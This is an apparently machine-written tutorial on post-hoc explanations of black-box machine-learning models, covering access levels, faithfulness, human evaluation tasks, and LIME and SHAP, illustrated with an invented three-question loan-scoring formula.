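# Post-hoc explanations of black-box models: using them to predict outputs, verify them and test their robustness

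## What a post-hoc explanation of a black-box model is

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's output that is produced after training, without simplifying the model. A bank that uses software to reject loan applications may need to give applicants reasons. A doctor may want to know which symptoms most influenced a program's diagnosis before acting on it. The field that tries to provide such explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI. These explanations range from short lists of weighted symptoms to paragraphs that a chatbot writes about its own answer.

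Researchers still do not agree on what counts as an explanation. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to review 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Only 11% of the papers formally defined what an explanation should achieve, while 77% proposed a new method. In a sample of 25 answers, the model's answers matched the researchers' own reading 88% of the time. A few distinctions are still stable enough to use.

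### The model and its observer

Mathematically, a model is a function f that takes an input x, such as the answers on a loan form, and returns an output f(x), such as a score or a decision. Each separate piece of the input, such as a person's age or the brightness of one pixel, is a feature. Training determines f by fitting it to past examples.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a black box as a model whose function is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or kept secret by its owner. A company's secret ten-line scoring formula stops being a black box once the company publishes it, but a deep neural network remains one even to someone who has all its weights, the numbers set by training. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) covers both cases by defining a black box as a model whose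 internals are either unknown to the observer or known but not interpretable by humans. Under this definition, the same model can be a black box to a customer but not to the engineer who wrote it.

Auditors describe levels of access to a model with terms from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to choose inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box access adds limited information about the model's internals, such as the probabilities from which a language model samples its words. White-box access is full access, including the weights and gradients. A gradient lists how fast the output changes as each number in the input changes slightly.

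An observer's access to the model limits which explanations they can compute. An observer who sees only outputs can find out which features mattered only by changing the input and seeing how the output changes. Gradients directly measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input. An observer with the weights can also study the steps between input and output. Casper and colleagues describe interfaces through which a developer could let outsiders run any computation on the model, including computing gradients, without letting them copy it.

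According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most current third-party evaluations of AI models use black-box access, in which evaluators see only the model's outputs. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that evaluators sometimes also see the chain of thought, the intermediate text that a language model writes on the way to its answer. Access labels are used inconsistently, so it is safer to state what an observer has access to than to rely on the label. For example, *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box access" to mean having a deployed system's logs and prompts but nothing from inside the model, which is nearly the reverse of what auditors mean by the term.

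Two other limits matter as much in practice. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, ask whether the observer can query the model at will or has only a fixed set of past decisions, and whether the observer knows all the features the model uses. For example, a person whom a bank has just refused typically has only one input and its output, and can't query the model again.

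### A lender with three questions

An invented lender makes these ideas easier to test. It asks each applicant three yes/no questions: whether they have a steady income, whether they live in a postcode on the lender's list, and whether their debt is low. Each yes counts as 1 and each no as 0, and the lender computes

score = 0.2 + 0.3 × (steady income) + 0.1 × (listed postcode) + 0.4 × (steady income × low debt)

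The model approves the loan if the score is 0.55 or more. The last term is a product, so it adds 0.4 only when an applicant has both a steady income and low debt. With three yes/no answers, there are eight possible kinds of applicant.

| Steady income | Listed postcode | Low debt | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0.2 | Decline |
| No | No | Yes | 0.2 | Decline |
| No | Yes | No | 0.3 | Decline |
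| No | Yes | Yes | 0.3 | Decline |
| Yes | No | No | 0.5 | Decline |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.9 | Approve |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.6 | Approve |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.0 | Approve |

The formula is here only so that readers can check explanations against it. A real applicant or outside auditor would not have it and would have to work from scores or, more often, from decisions alone. Decisions alone don't show whether an applicant missed by 0.05 or by 0.35.

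Suppose the postcode has no bearing on whether people repay. It is then a spurious feature, one that the model uses although it is irrelevant to the prediction. The postcode changes the decision only for people with a steady income and high debt, whom the lender approves at 0.6 if their postcode is on the list and declines at 0.5 if it is not. An auditor could easily miss this effect by testing only applicants with low debt.

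An auditor can try all eight combinations of answers to three yes/no questions. Thirty questions would give more than a billion combinations, and a photograph has vastly more possible values. Casper and colleagues point out that, for models of realistic size, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about the system's behaviour in general without further assumptions. Explanations are attractive because they seem to offer a substitute for the queries that nobody can make.

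### Explaining afterwards and building to be readable

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, divides the ways of making sense of a model into transparency and post-hoc interpretation. Transparency means understanding the model's mechanism. Post-hoc interpretation extracts useful information from a trained model, often without clarifying that mechanism. Lipton compares it to how people explain their decisions. They can give reasons while knowing nothing about their own neurons, and the process that produces the reasons may be distinct from the one that produced the decision. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) makes a similar distinction, in which post-hoc explanations concern how a model behaved and why, while transparency concerns how it functions.

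*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses E(f, x) to denote an explanation of the model f at the input x. For a post-hoc explanation, E is something other than f, and a separate procedure has to produce it. A model that people can read is its own explanation, so E(f) = f. The lender's formula is such a model for anyone who has it, because they can put in the three answers, do the sum by hand and see where each tenth of a point came from.

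Designers usually make a model readable by restricting its form in advance, for example by allowing it only a few features or requiring that the score never fall as income rises. Guidotti and colleagues list three families that researchers commonly accept as readable: decision trees, if-then rules and linear models, which add up weighted features. But Lipton observes that a deep enough tree or a linear model with enough features can be harder to understand than a compact neural network. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat built-in readability as a claim that needs testing like any other. Their example is attention, the part of many language models that sets how much each word draws on the others. Researchers had treated attention weights as an explanation until several studies cast doubt on that reading.

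Rudin argues that models used for high-stakes decisions should be readable in the first place. Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, also prefer readable models where feasible, but they note that many modern models, including large language models, have no known readable equivalent, so post-hoc methods are often the only ones available. They count even the study of a network's internal computations as post-hoc. Lipton's scheme would more likely place it under transparency, though Lipton concedes that the division is not absolute.

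### One output or the whole model

A local explanation accounts for one output for one input. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all inputs. The lender's decisions happen to have a short global explanation: it approves exactly those people who have a steady income and either low debt or a listed postcode. This rule fits all eight rows of the table. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) acknowledge in *Why Should I Trust You?* that finding a global explanation that is both accurate and readable remains a challenge for complex models. This is the main reason so much of the field uses local explanations.

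An explanation that is correct for one input may be wrong for another. For example, paying off debt does not change the score of an applicant with no steady income, so a correct local explanation gives debt no weight. For an applicant with a steady income, paying off debt adds 0.4 to the score. Ribeiro and colleagues note that features that matter globally may not matter locally, and vice versa. Heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that influenced an output, can apply very narrowly. Lipton warns that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.

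Local explanations often apply to similar inputs as well as the single case, so someone has to decide which inputs count as similar. In the lender example, the natural choice is the applicant's three neighbours, who each differ in one answer. Photographs and free text have no obvious equivalent, and Moshkovitz and colleagues criticise popular methods for leaving the size of the neighbourhood to a setting whose meaning nobody has spelled out.

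### The forms that explanations take

At 0.5, the lender declines the applicant with a steady income, an unlisted postcode and high debt. Most of the common forms of explanation could apply to that decision.

- A feature attribution gives each feature a number for its contribution to the output, such as a positive number for the steady income.
- A surrogate model is a simple model that someone fits to imitate the black box, often only near one input.
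- A rule states conditions under which the output stays the same, such as "if the postcode is unlisted and the debt is high, the lender declines".
- A counterfactual explanation names a small change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "with low debt, you would have got the loan".
- A heat map, also called a saliency map, is a feature attribution drawn as colour over an image or signal, and so suits an X-ray better than a loan form.
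- A self-explanation is a language model's own statement, in words, of why it gave an answer.

Feature attribution is the most common form of explanation in practice. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, of whom 70.6% had used it in a recent project, with 16 different techniques between them. The sample is small and may over-represent people who like these tools.

Subhash and colleagues note that a surrogate returns a prediction that a reader can compare with the model's output, whereas a list of attributions alone does not provide a way to predict anything. For self-explanations, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) distinguishes explanations that the model gives when asked after it has answered from the chain of thought it writes while working towards the answer, and only the first kind is strictly post-hoc.

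### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model's output depends on, and plausible if people find it convincing. In the standard statement of this distinction, Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness as accuracy about the model's true reasoning process. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility so that an explanation can be convincing whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model was right.

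The lender gives a score of 0.6 to an applicant with a steady income, a listed postcode and high debt, and approves the loan. Suppose the approval letter attributes the decision to the steady income and says the address played no part. Most readers would accept this, but it is false, because the same person at an unlisted address would have scored 0.5 and been rejected. A letter that named the postcode would be faithful but would sound absurd to many people.

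Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here. A developer can easily produce such explanations by training a second system on reasons that people have written. That system will produce similar, fluent reasons, but nothing ties them to the first model's computation.

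People cannot detect the fault by reading the explanation either, because they would need to know already how the model reasoned, and then they would not need an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject judging explanations by whether they help people make better decisions. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the explanations that highlight words and would make better decisions, even though every highlight misstated what the model had used.

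Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, propose a more demanding test: reading a faithful explanation should make someone better at guessing the model's answers to similar inputs. Random highlights would be unlikely to pass. The test depends heavily on which similar inputs are chosen, as an example from Rudin shows. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from a person's age and criminal record but never receives their race. Because race is correlated with both in the data, a stand-in model that uses race could imitate the original's predictions quite well and still misdescribe what it computes. Ordinary test cases would not expose this, but changing the recorded race while keeping age and criminal record fixed would, because that could change the stand-in's output but not the original's.

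Few explanations pass every such test, so Jacovi and Goldberg want to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may vary between models and between regions of inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) does the same, but requires that any check be able to refute the explanation. For example, the rule "the lender approves everyone with a steady income" gives the right decision in seven of the table's eight rows. Its only error is for one kind of applicant with a steady income, so it is right about everyone without one.

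Rudin regards such partial agreement as a reason for distrust. If an explanation matches the model in only 90% of cases, a user who cannot tell which cases those are has no firm basis for relying on it in any particular case. Grading faithfulness by region answers this objection only when someone can find out which region a case belongs to. The table gives the region in the lender example, but the observer of a real black box has to find it by testing.

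## Three tasks: predicting an output, verifying it, and judging what would change it

One way to test an explanation is to give it to people and see what they can do with it. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that researchers mostly judged explanations by whether they looked reasonable, and sorted the alternatives by realism and cost. In the most realistic and expensive tests, people do the real job, such as doctors making diagnoses. The cheapest tests involve no people and score the explanation with a formula, for example by its length. Simplified tasks for ordinary people fall in between, and their results should depend only on the explanation's quality, not on whether the model's output is right.

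Doshi-Velez and Kim described two tasks that test what a person can work out from an explanation. In forward simulation, the person gets an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, even if that output is wrong. In counterfactual simulation, the person also gets the output and must find a change to the input that would change the output to a desired one.

A year later, a team that included both researchers studied verification. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) gave people an input, an explanation and an output, and asked whether the output was consistent with the input and the explanation. They chose this task because people can do it from the explanation alone. Spotting that a system is about to make a mistake also takes knowledge of the world, which varies from person to person and is hard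 to control in an experiment.

Much the same team then tested all three tasks together in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019). They also revised the counterfactual task by specifying the change themselves, so people only had to judge its effect. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), which tested machine-made explanations, took a similar approach because asking people to invent their own changes is hard on a large scale.

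### The tasks applied to the lender

Suppose the lender publishes its true rule, which is to approve anyone with a steady income and either low debt or a listed postcode. An applicant has a steady income, a listed postcode and high debt.

| Task | What the person gets | What they must answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The rule and the applicant's details | What will the lender decide? | Approve |
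| Verification | The rule, the details and a suggested decision, "decline" | Does this decision agree with the rule? | No |
| Counterfactual task | The rule, the details, the decision "approve" and a change: the postcode is now unlisted | Would the decision change? | Yes |

In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version of the counterfactual task, the person would have to find a change that turns the approval into a refusal. The two single changes that would do this are losing the steady income and moving to an unlisted postcode.

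People outside the laboratory have reasons to do all three tasks. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019), a later version of the study by Lage and colleagues, links verification to a user who expects a certain prediction and wants to know if the system makes the same one. It links the counterfactual task to someone checking whether a person of another race or gender would have got the same result. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a defence attorney whose client has received a computed risk score. The attorney may want to recalculate the score, and then argue about how much it would change if a detail of the client's life were different.

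### Recipes and medicines for aliens

Lage and colleagues used fictional aliens to keep participants from relying on existing knowledge. In one version of the experiment, a computer system recommended meals based on what each alien liked to eat in different circumstances, and in the other, it recommended medicines for each alien's symptoms. Every question involved a new alien, so participants couldn't use what they had learned about the previous one. An on-screen glossary showed which foods or drugs belonged to which group.

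The explanations were lists of if-then rules, known as decision sets. A typical line linked circumstances such as "rainy and grumpy or calm" to food groups such as "dairy or vegetables". The researchers wrote the rules by hand to resemble the ones that software learns from data, and they made them harder in three ways:

- Length: the list had 2, 5 or 10 lines, and each line's conclusion had 2 or 5 terms.
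- New concepts: the list used 1, 3 or 5 intermediate ideas. Some lists defined each idea on its own line and then used its name, as when Narayanan and colleagues defined "windy" as "checking the news or coughing". Others spelled the idea out wherever it applied.
- Repetition: the alien's circumstances appeared 2, 3, 4 or 5 times in the rules.

The researchers tested each of these with both recipes and medicines, making six experiments. They recruited 150 people for each experiment, 900 in all, through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They kept only the 367 who got a full set of practice questions right and never spent more than five minutes on one question. Participants did all three tasks and were told to put accuracy first and speed second.

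Simulation was the fastest task in all six experiments. The table shows how many more seconds the other two took on average, for correct answers only and after adjusting for the complexity of the rules.

| Experiment | Verification | Counterfactual task |
|---|---|---|
| Length, recipes | +4.1 | +13.7 |
| Length, medicines | +10.5 | +21.0 |
| New concepts, recipes | +15.4 | +19.9 |
| New concepts, medicines | +16.3 | +8.6 |
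| Repetition, recipes | +13.7 | +16.6 |
| Repetition, medicines | +13.0 | +20.3 |

The two smallest differences, 4.1 and 8.6 seconds, are not statistically significant once the researchers correct for having run many tests.

People were also least accurate on the counterfactual task. Their odds of answering correctly were 0.18 to 0.69 times the odds for simulation, depending on the experiment. They were slightly more accurate at verification than at simulation, but that comparison is unfair because verification was a yes/no question, which is easier to guess than picking the right items from a list, as simulation required. People did worst on the counterfactual task even though it was also a yes/no question and guessing should have helped.

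Each new concept added about six seconds to the time people took to answer, and each extra line added about one second. Repetition had no clear effect. The researchers were surprised that people answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when a concept was written out where it was used than when it was named and defined on a separate line. Narayanan and colleagues had found the same in their verification experiments, for which they recruited 600 people.

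### Why the other tasks took longer

Lage and colleagues think that people doing verification or the counterfactual task probably simulated first and then did something more. In an earlier workshop version of the study, they attributed the delay to "an extra checking step". To verify the decision "decline" in the lender example, a person would work out that the rule leads to "approve" and then compare the two.

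The counterfactual questions about aliens took even more work than the one about the lender. People had to say whether a change in circumstances, such as different weather, would change the alien's satisfaction with a suggested meal. The change always made a different line of the rules apply, but the same meal might satisfy both lines. So the obvious method was to check the meal twice, under the original circumstances and under the altered ones.

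People always answered the verification questions first, then the simulation questions, then the counterfactual ones, so a lack of practice can't explain why the counterfactual task was slow. The account of the steps people took is a guess, because the researchers recorded only times, answers and difficulty ratings. It also doesn't fit the medicine experiment on new concepts well, since the counterfactual task added less time there than verification did.

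Slack and colleagues got the opposite result, possibly because of how they ran their study. They gave 1,000 people three small models with all the arithmetic laid out, and analysed the 930 who passed a simple attention check and confirmed that they had tried. Each person first worked out a model's output by hand, then answered a "what if" question about a slightly different input with their earlier working still on the screen. The "what if" question took much less time than the simulation, which makes sense if simulating is the slow part, because people had already done most of it.

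People may have been that fast partly because they were guessing. With decision trees, they got 77% of answers right on both tasks. With small neural networks, they got 60% right when simulating the model and 54% right on the "what if" question, a result that chance could explain.

### What the alien experiments could not test

The rules people read as explanations also determined the correct answers, so the explanations were true by construction. No black box produced the aliens' recommendations. In their later version, Lage and colleagues call the same rule lists "models" instead of explanations, which requires no other change to the design. The study therefore measured whether people can use an explanation, but it could not measure whether an explanation is faithful.

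Suppose people are told the false rule "the lender approves everyone with a steady income" and then asked about the one kind of applicant with a steady income that it rejects. Anyone who follows the rule will answer "approve". That answer is right if scored against the rule but wrong if scored against the lender's real decisions.

A different problem with using the real decisions is that a bad score is ambiguous. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) points out that simulation tasks can test faithfulness and intelligibility together. A good score therefore suggests that the explanation has both, at least for the inputs tested, but a bad score could mean either that the explanation was false or that people didn't understand it. Lage and colleagues used true rules, so they could be sure that any difficulty came from reading them.

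Lage and colleagues' sample also limits their findings, because more than half of the recruits failed to qualify and those who remained were already fairly good at following logical rules. They say that future work has to connect these basic tasks to real ones, such as finding errors or deciding whether to trust a model.

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports an attempt to make that connection, with discouraging results. People saw photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether each meal's fat content was above a given level. The explanation was either pictures of similar meals or a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised. The 183 people who had to predict the AI's answer scored 64% with both kinds of explanation, and most preferred the pictures.

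A separate group judged the fat content themselves, with advice from the AI. Most of the 65 people in this group who saw explanations preferred the ingredient lists. But when the AI's advice was wrong, they reached the right answer 63% of the time with pictures and 48% with ingredients. The prediction task had not shown this difference. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that a prediction task forces people to study the explanation, which they can ignore when making a real decision.

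### Three meanings of "verify"

Researchers use "verify" for at least three different checks, and an output or explanation that passes one can fail another.

- Consistency: does the output agree with the explanation? This is what Narayanan and Lage's teams tested, and what "verification" means here.
- Correctness: is the output right? For a loan, this means asking whether the applicant will repay.
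- Faithfulness: does the explanation agree with the model?

None of these is formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that a program meets a specification.

The applicant with a steady income, a listed postcode and high debt, whom the lender approves at 0.6, later defaults. The approval letter gives the false rule that everyone with a steady income is approved. The approval is consistent with the letter, but the letter is not faithful and the approval was a mistake. If the lender corrects the letter to give its true rule, the letter becomes faithful and the approval is still consistent with it, but the loan is just as bad.

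An observer learns more from a failed consistency check than from a passed one. If the lender declines someone with a steady income, that decision proves the letter's rule false, provided the lender's records are accurate. Approving such an applicant is consistent with both the letter's rule and the one the lender actually uses.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, use "verification" to mean checking whether an AI's answer is correct, and they argue that this check matters most for people taking advice from an AI. For example, if an AI claims that a maze has a solution and draws the path, a person can trace it in seconds, much faster than solving the maze. How the AI found the path doesn't affect the check, so the explanation's faithfulness matters little. The check can confirm the AI's claim but can't refute it, because a path that runs through a wall doesn't prove that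 the maze has no solution.

Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies of people making decisions with AI advice. In five of them, the explanation let people check the answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Of the other 24 results, 21 showed no such gain, and the three that did also showed it when people saw only the advice and a confidence score. Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking after the results were known, so the pattern is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. It still suggests that many explanations disappoint because they don't help people check the answer. For example, a list of the features behind a loan decision doesn't show whether the applicant will repay.

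### Two meanings of "robust"

Doshi-Velez and Kim call a model robust if it keeps performing well when its inputs vary. Similarly, a single output is robust if it stays the same when the input changes a little. An explanation is robust if it stays much the same under such a change.

The lender's formula shows that an explanation can be stable when the output is not. Suppose the explanation lists how much switching each of the applicant's answers would change the score. For someone with a steady income, an unlisted postcode and high debt, the numbers are 0.3 for income, 0.1 for postcode and 0.4 for debt. If that person moves to a listed postcode, the decision changes from decline to approve, but the three numbers stay the same.

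Another applicant has no steady income, an unlisted postcode and high debt. The lender declines, and no single change would reverse the decision. The numbers are 0.3 for income, 0.1 for postcode and 0 for debt, which counts only alongside a steady income. If the applicant finds steady work, the lender still declines, but the number for debt rises from 0 to 0.4. The explanation changes even though the output stays the same, and it is accurate both times. A method that gave the same numbers in both cases would be wrong in at least one.

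The properties an explanation needs depend on the task. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) ran experiments with simulated users and then with real ones. Faithful explanations helped people predict an output, and robust explanations helped them answer "what if" questions. This is plausible, since a person answering a "what if" question uses an explanation of one input to judge another. However, such results are difficult to compare because robustness alone has more than 23 mathematical definitions, according to a survey the paper cites.

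## Predicting outputs with a simpler stand-in: LIME, SHAP and anchors

The participants in the alien experiments had the true rules in front of them. Someone studying a real black box has to vary the input, record the outputs, and summarize the records in a form short enough to read. LIME, SHAP and anchors are three popular ways of doing this. LIME and SHAP produce a short sum of weights, and anchors produces an if-then rule. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats any explanation of an output as a model in its own right. A reader can then use the explanation to make predictions, and an auditor can count how many are wrong.

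### How LIME fits a line to altered inputs

Ribeiro and colleagues published LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, in 2016. It works on any model because it needs only the outputs. More than 21,000 papers had cited it by January 2025, according to Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?* The method has four steps:

1. Divide the input into pieces that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in a photograph.
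2. Make altered copies by removing random sets of words or greying out random patches, and get the model's output for each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original: π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²). Here D is the distance between the original x and the copy z, and σ is the kernel width, which sets how fast the weight falls.
4. Fit a linear formula g to the outputs, so that errors on nearby copies count most.

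The fit looks for the formula g that makes this quantity as small as possible:

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over all the altered copies. f(z) is the model's output for a copy, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which pieces are present in the copy. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which in the original version rules out formulas with more than K pieces. Finding the best K pieces exactly would take too long, so LIME picks them with the lasso, a form of regression that shrinks weak weights to zero, and then refits the weights of the remaining pieces.

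Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a program that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. LIME gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this spurious feature. But LIME can only give weight to the pieces it starts with, so greying out patches of a photograph will not show that a model labels it "retro" because of its sepia tint.

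For tables of numbers, the standard LIME software also splits each feature into four ranges by default and treats a value as unchanged if it stays in the same range. The explanation therefore stays much the same while a person's details remain within their ranges, but can change completely when one crosses a boundary. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analyse this method mathematically and prove that, for a linear model, LIME's weights are proportional to the true ones. They also prove that features the model ignores get a weight of zero, apart from sampling noise. For models built from decision trees, however, they find artefacts that could mislead a reader. In their earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), they advise against reading much into the exact size of a weight.

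### The lender as a straight line

The lender has only eight kinds of applicant, so no sampling is necessary. If all eight count equally, the linear formula with the smallest squared error is

score ≈ 0.1 + 0.5 × (steady income) + 0.2 × (low debt) + 0.1 × (listed postcode)

This formula is off by exactly 0.1 in every row of the table, but with the lender's cut-off of 0.55, it still predicts seven of the eight decisions correctly. It is wrong about the applicant with a steady income, high debt and an unlisted postcode. The formula gives a score of 0.6, which would mean approval, but the lender's real score is 0.5, so the lender declines the loan.

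The error comes from the 0.4 that the lender adds only when steady income and low debt occur together, which statisticians call an interaction. A sum of separate weights cannot represent an interaction, so the fit adds 0.2 for steady income and 0.2 for low debt, and subtracts 0.1 from the constant. As a result, an applicant with steady income but high debt gets 0.1 more than the lender would give. Any other choice of weights would also miss the lender's score by at least 0.1 in at least one row.

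Decisions are easier for a surrogate to imitate than scores. A points system that gives 2 points for steady income, 1 for low debt and 1 for a listed postcode, and approves at 3 points, reproduces all eight decisions. A surrogate's measured fidelity, meaning how closely it imitates the model, therefore depends on which outputs the researchers compare and over which inputs. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) follows the usual practice of comparing the surrogate with the model on the altered copies generated around the input. This can show a poor fit, but it doesn't test inputs outside the sample.

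### How near is "local"?

The kernel width sets how much weight distant cases get. The next table shows the fit repeated around the applicant with a steady income, low debt and a listed postcode, whose true score is 1.0. In the first row, all eight cases count equally. In the later rows, a case's weight falls with each answer that differs from this applicant's.

| Weight left after each changed answer | Income | Low debt | Postcode | Predicted score without low debt (true: 0.6) | Predicted score without low debt or income (true: 0.3) |
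|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| A quarter | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| A ninth | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.64 | −0.02 |
| Almost none | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.10 |

As the neighbourhood shrinks, the formula becomes exact for changes to one feature and less accurate for changes to two. The weight for low debt rises from 0.2 to 0.4, although neither the lender nor the applicant has changed.

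In *s-LIME*, Gaudel et al. (2022) explained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, trained on data about wine. Changing the kernel width drastically changed the explanation, and at a width of 0.1 the explanation gave every feature a weight of zero. This is probably because almost all the weight in the regression then falls on copies whose features are all in the same ranges as the original's, so the regression has nothing to compare them with. Gaudel et al. note that the standard setting of 0.75 comes with no justification.

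In *OptiLIME* (2020), widening the kernel made repeated runs agree more closely but also made the line fit the model less well. Other researchers have changed the sampling or dropped the straight line. *ABLE* (2025) lists several variants of LIME that try to choose better altered copies, since the quality of the fit depends heavily on them. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) draws its samples from a small ball around the input and fits a surrogate that can curve. Its error was significantly lower than LIME's for every dataset and type of model in the study. But surrogates are meant to be readable, and a curved formula is harder to read than a list of weights.

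### How SHAP shares out a score

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) starts from a method that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for the real input and its output for some reference.

The method needs a value function, v(S), which gives the model's output when only the features in the set S are known. When feature i joins the set, it adds v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). The amount can depend on which features are already there, so Shapley averages it over every order in which the features could join. With d features, the value for feature i is

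φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S that leave out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i.

The applicant with all three features scores 1.0, and the reference, someone who answers no to everything, scores 0.2. The three answers can switch from no to yes in six orders. Steady income adds 0.3 when it comes before low debt and 0.7 when it comes after. Each happens in three of the six orders, so the Shapley value of steady income is 0.5. Low debt adds nothing when it comes before steady income and 0.4 when it comes after, so its value is 0.2. A listed postcode always adds 0.1. The three values sum to 0.8, the difference between the two scores.

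Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values meet three conditions at once. The values must add up to the model's output, a missing feature must have a value of zero, and a feature's value must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of other features. LIME's usual weights can break the first or third condition.

These guarantees don't make the values safe for predicting the effect of a change. A reader who sees 0.2 next to "low debt" might subtract it and expect the applicant to score 0.8 after taking on more debt, but the lender would give 0.6. The 0.2 is an average of what low debt adds without a steady income, which is nothing, and what it adds with one, which is 0.4. This applicant has a steady income, so taking on more debt removes the full 0.4. The same interaction led the linear fit to approve the wrong person.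 Both methods split the 0.4 evenly between income and debt, although losing either the steady income or the low debt removes all of it.

SHAP gave the same three weights here as the equally weighted fit, but the two methods can differ. If the lender paid a bonus only to applicants who met three conditions, Shapley values would give each condition a third of the bonus, while the equally weighted fit would give each a quarter. The fit's weights match the Banzhaf value, an alternative to the Shapley value from game theory. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the Banzhaf value gives equal weight to every combination of features, whereas the Shapley value gives equal weight to every order in which features can be added.

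The exact calculation needs an output for every combination of features, and Sarpong and Commey consider that generally infeasible beyond about 20 of them. One shortcut is to average over a random sample of orders. Another, Kernel SHAP, uses LIME's regression with different weights. A copy that keeps k of the d features gets a weight of

(d − 1) / [ C(d, k) × k × (d − k) ]

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from d. With 15 features, a copy that keeps only one feature, or all but one, counts 1,716 times as much as a copy that keeps seven. LIME favours only the copies that stay close to the original. For models made of decision trees, a method called TreeSHAP gets exact values quickly by using the structure of the trees.

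### What counts as a missing feature

Most models can't accept missing inputs, so each feature that v(S) leaves out needs a replacement value. Different replacement values give very different explanations for the same applicant and lender.

| What replaces the missing answers | Starting score | Income | Low debt | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No to all three | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Steady income, high debt, listed postcode | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
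| An average over all eight kinds of applicant | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

All of these rows are valid, and each explains the gap between 1.0 and a different starting score. The middle row answers the reader's question about taking on more debt because its reference differs from the applicant only in debt. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution depends on such choices and that studies should report them alongside the numbers.

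When features are correlated, we must also choose how to fill in missing answers. Suppose that, among the lender's customers, steady income and low debt always go together, that half the customers have both, and that postcode is unrelated to either. An "interventional" value function fills in missing answers from the customer records without regard to the known answers. It gives our applicant 0.25 for income and 0.1 for low debt, but computing these values requires scoring people with a steady income and high debt, and no such customer exists. A "conditional" value function uses only records that match the known answers. It gives 0.175 to each feature, because knowing one reveals the other.

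Both results are valid, but the interventional values describe the lender's formula more directly, while the conditional ones also reflect facts about its customers. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional version. To make the calculation easier, they suggest assuming that features are independent, which gives the interventional version. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree only when the features really are independent.

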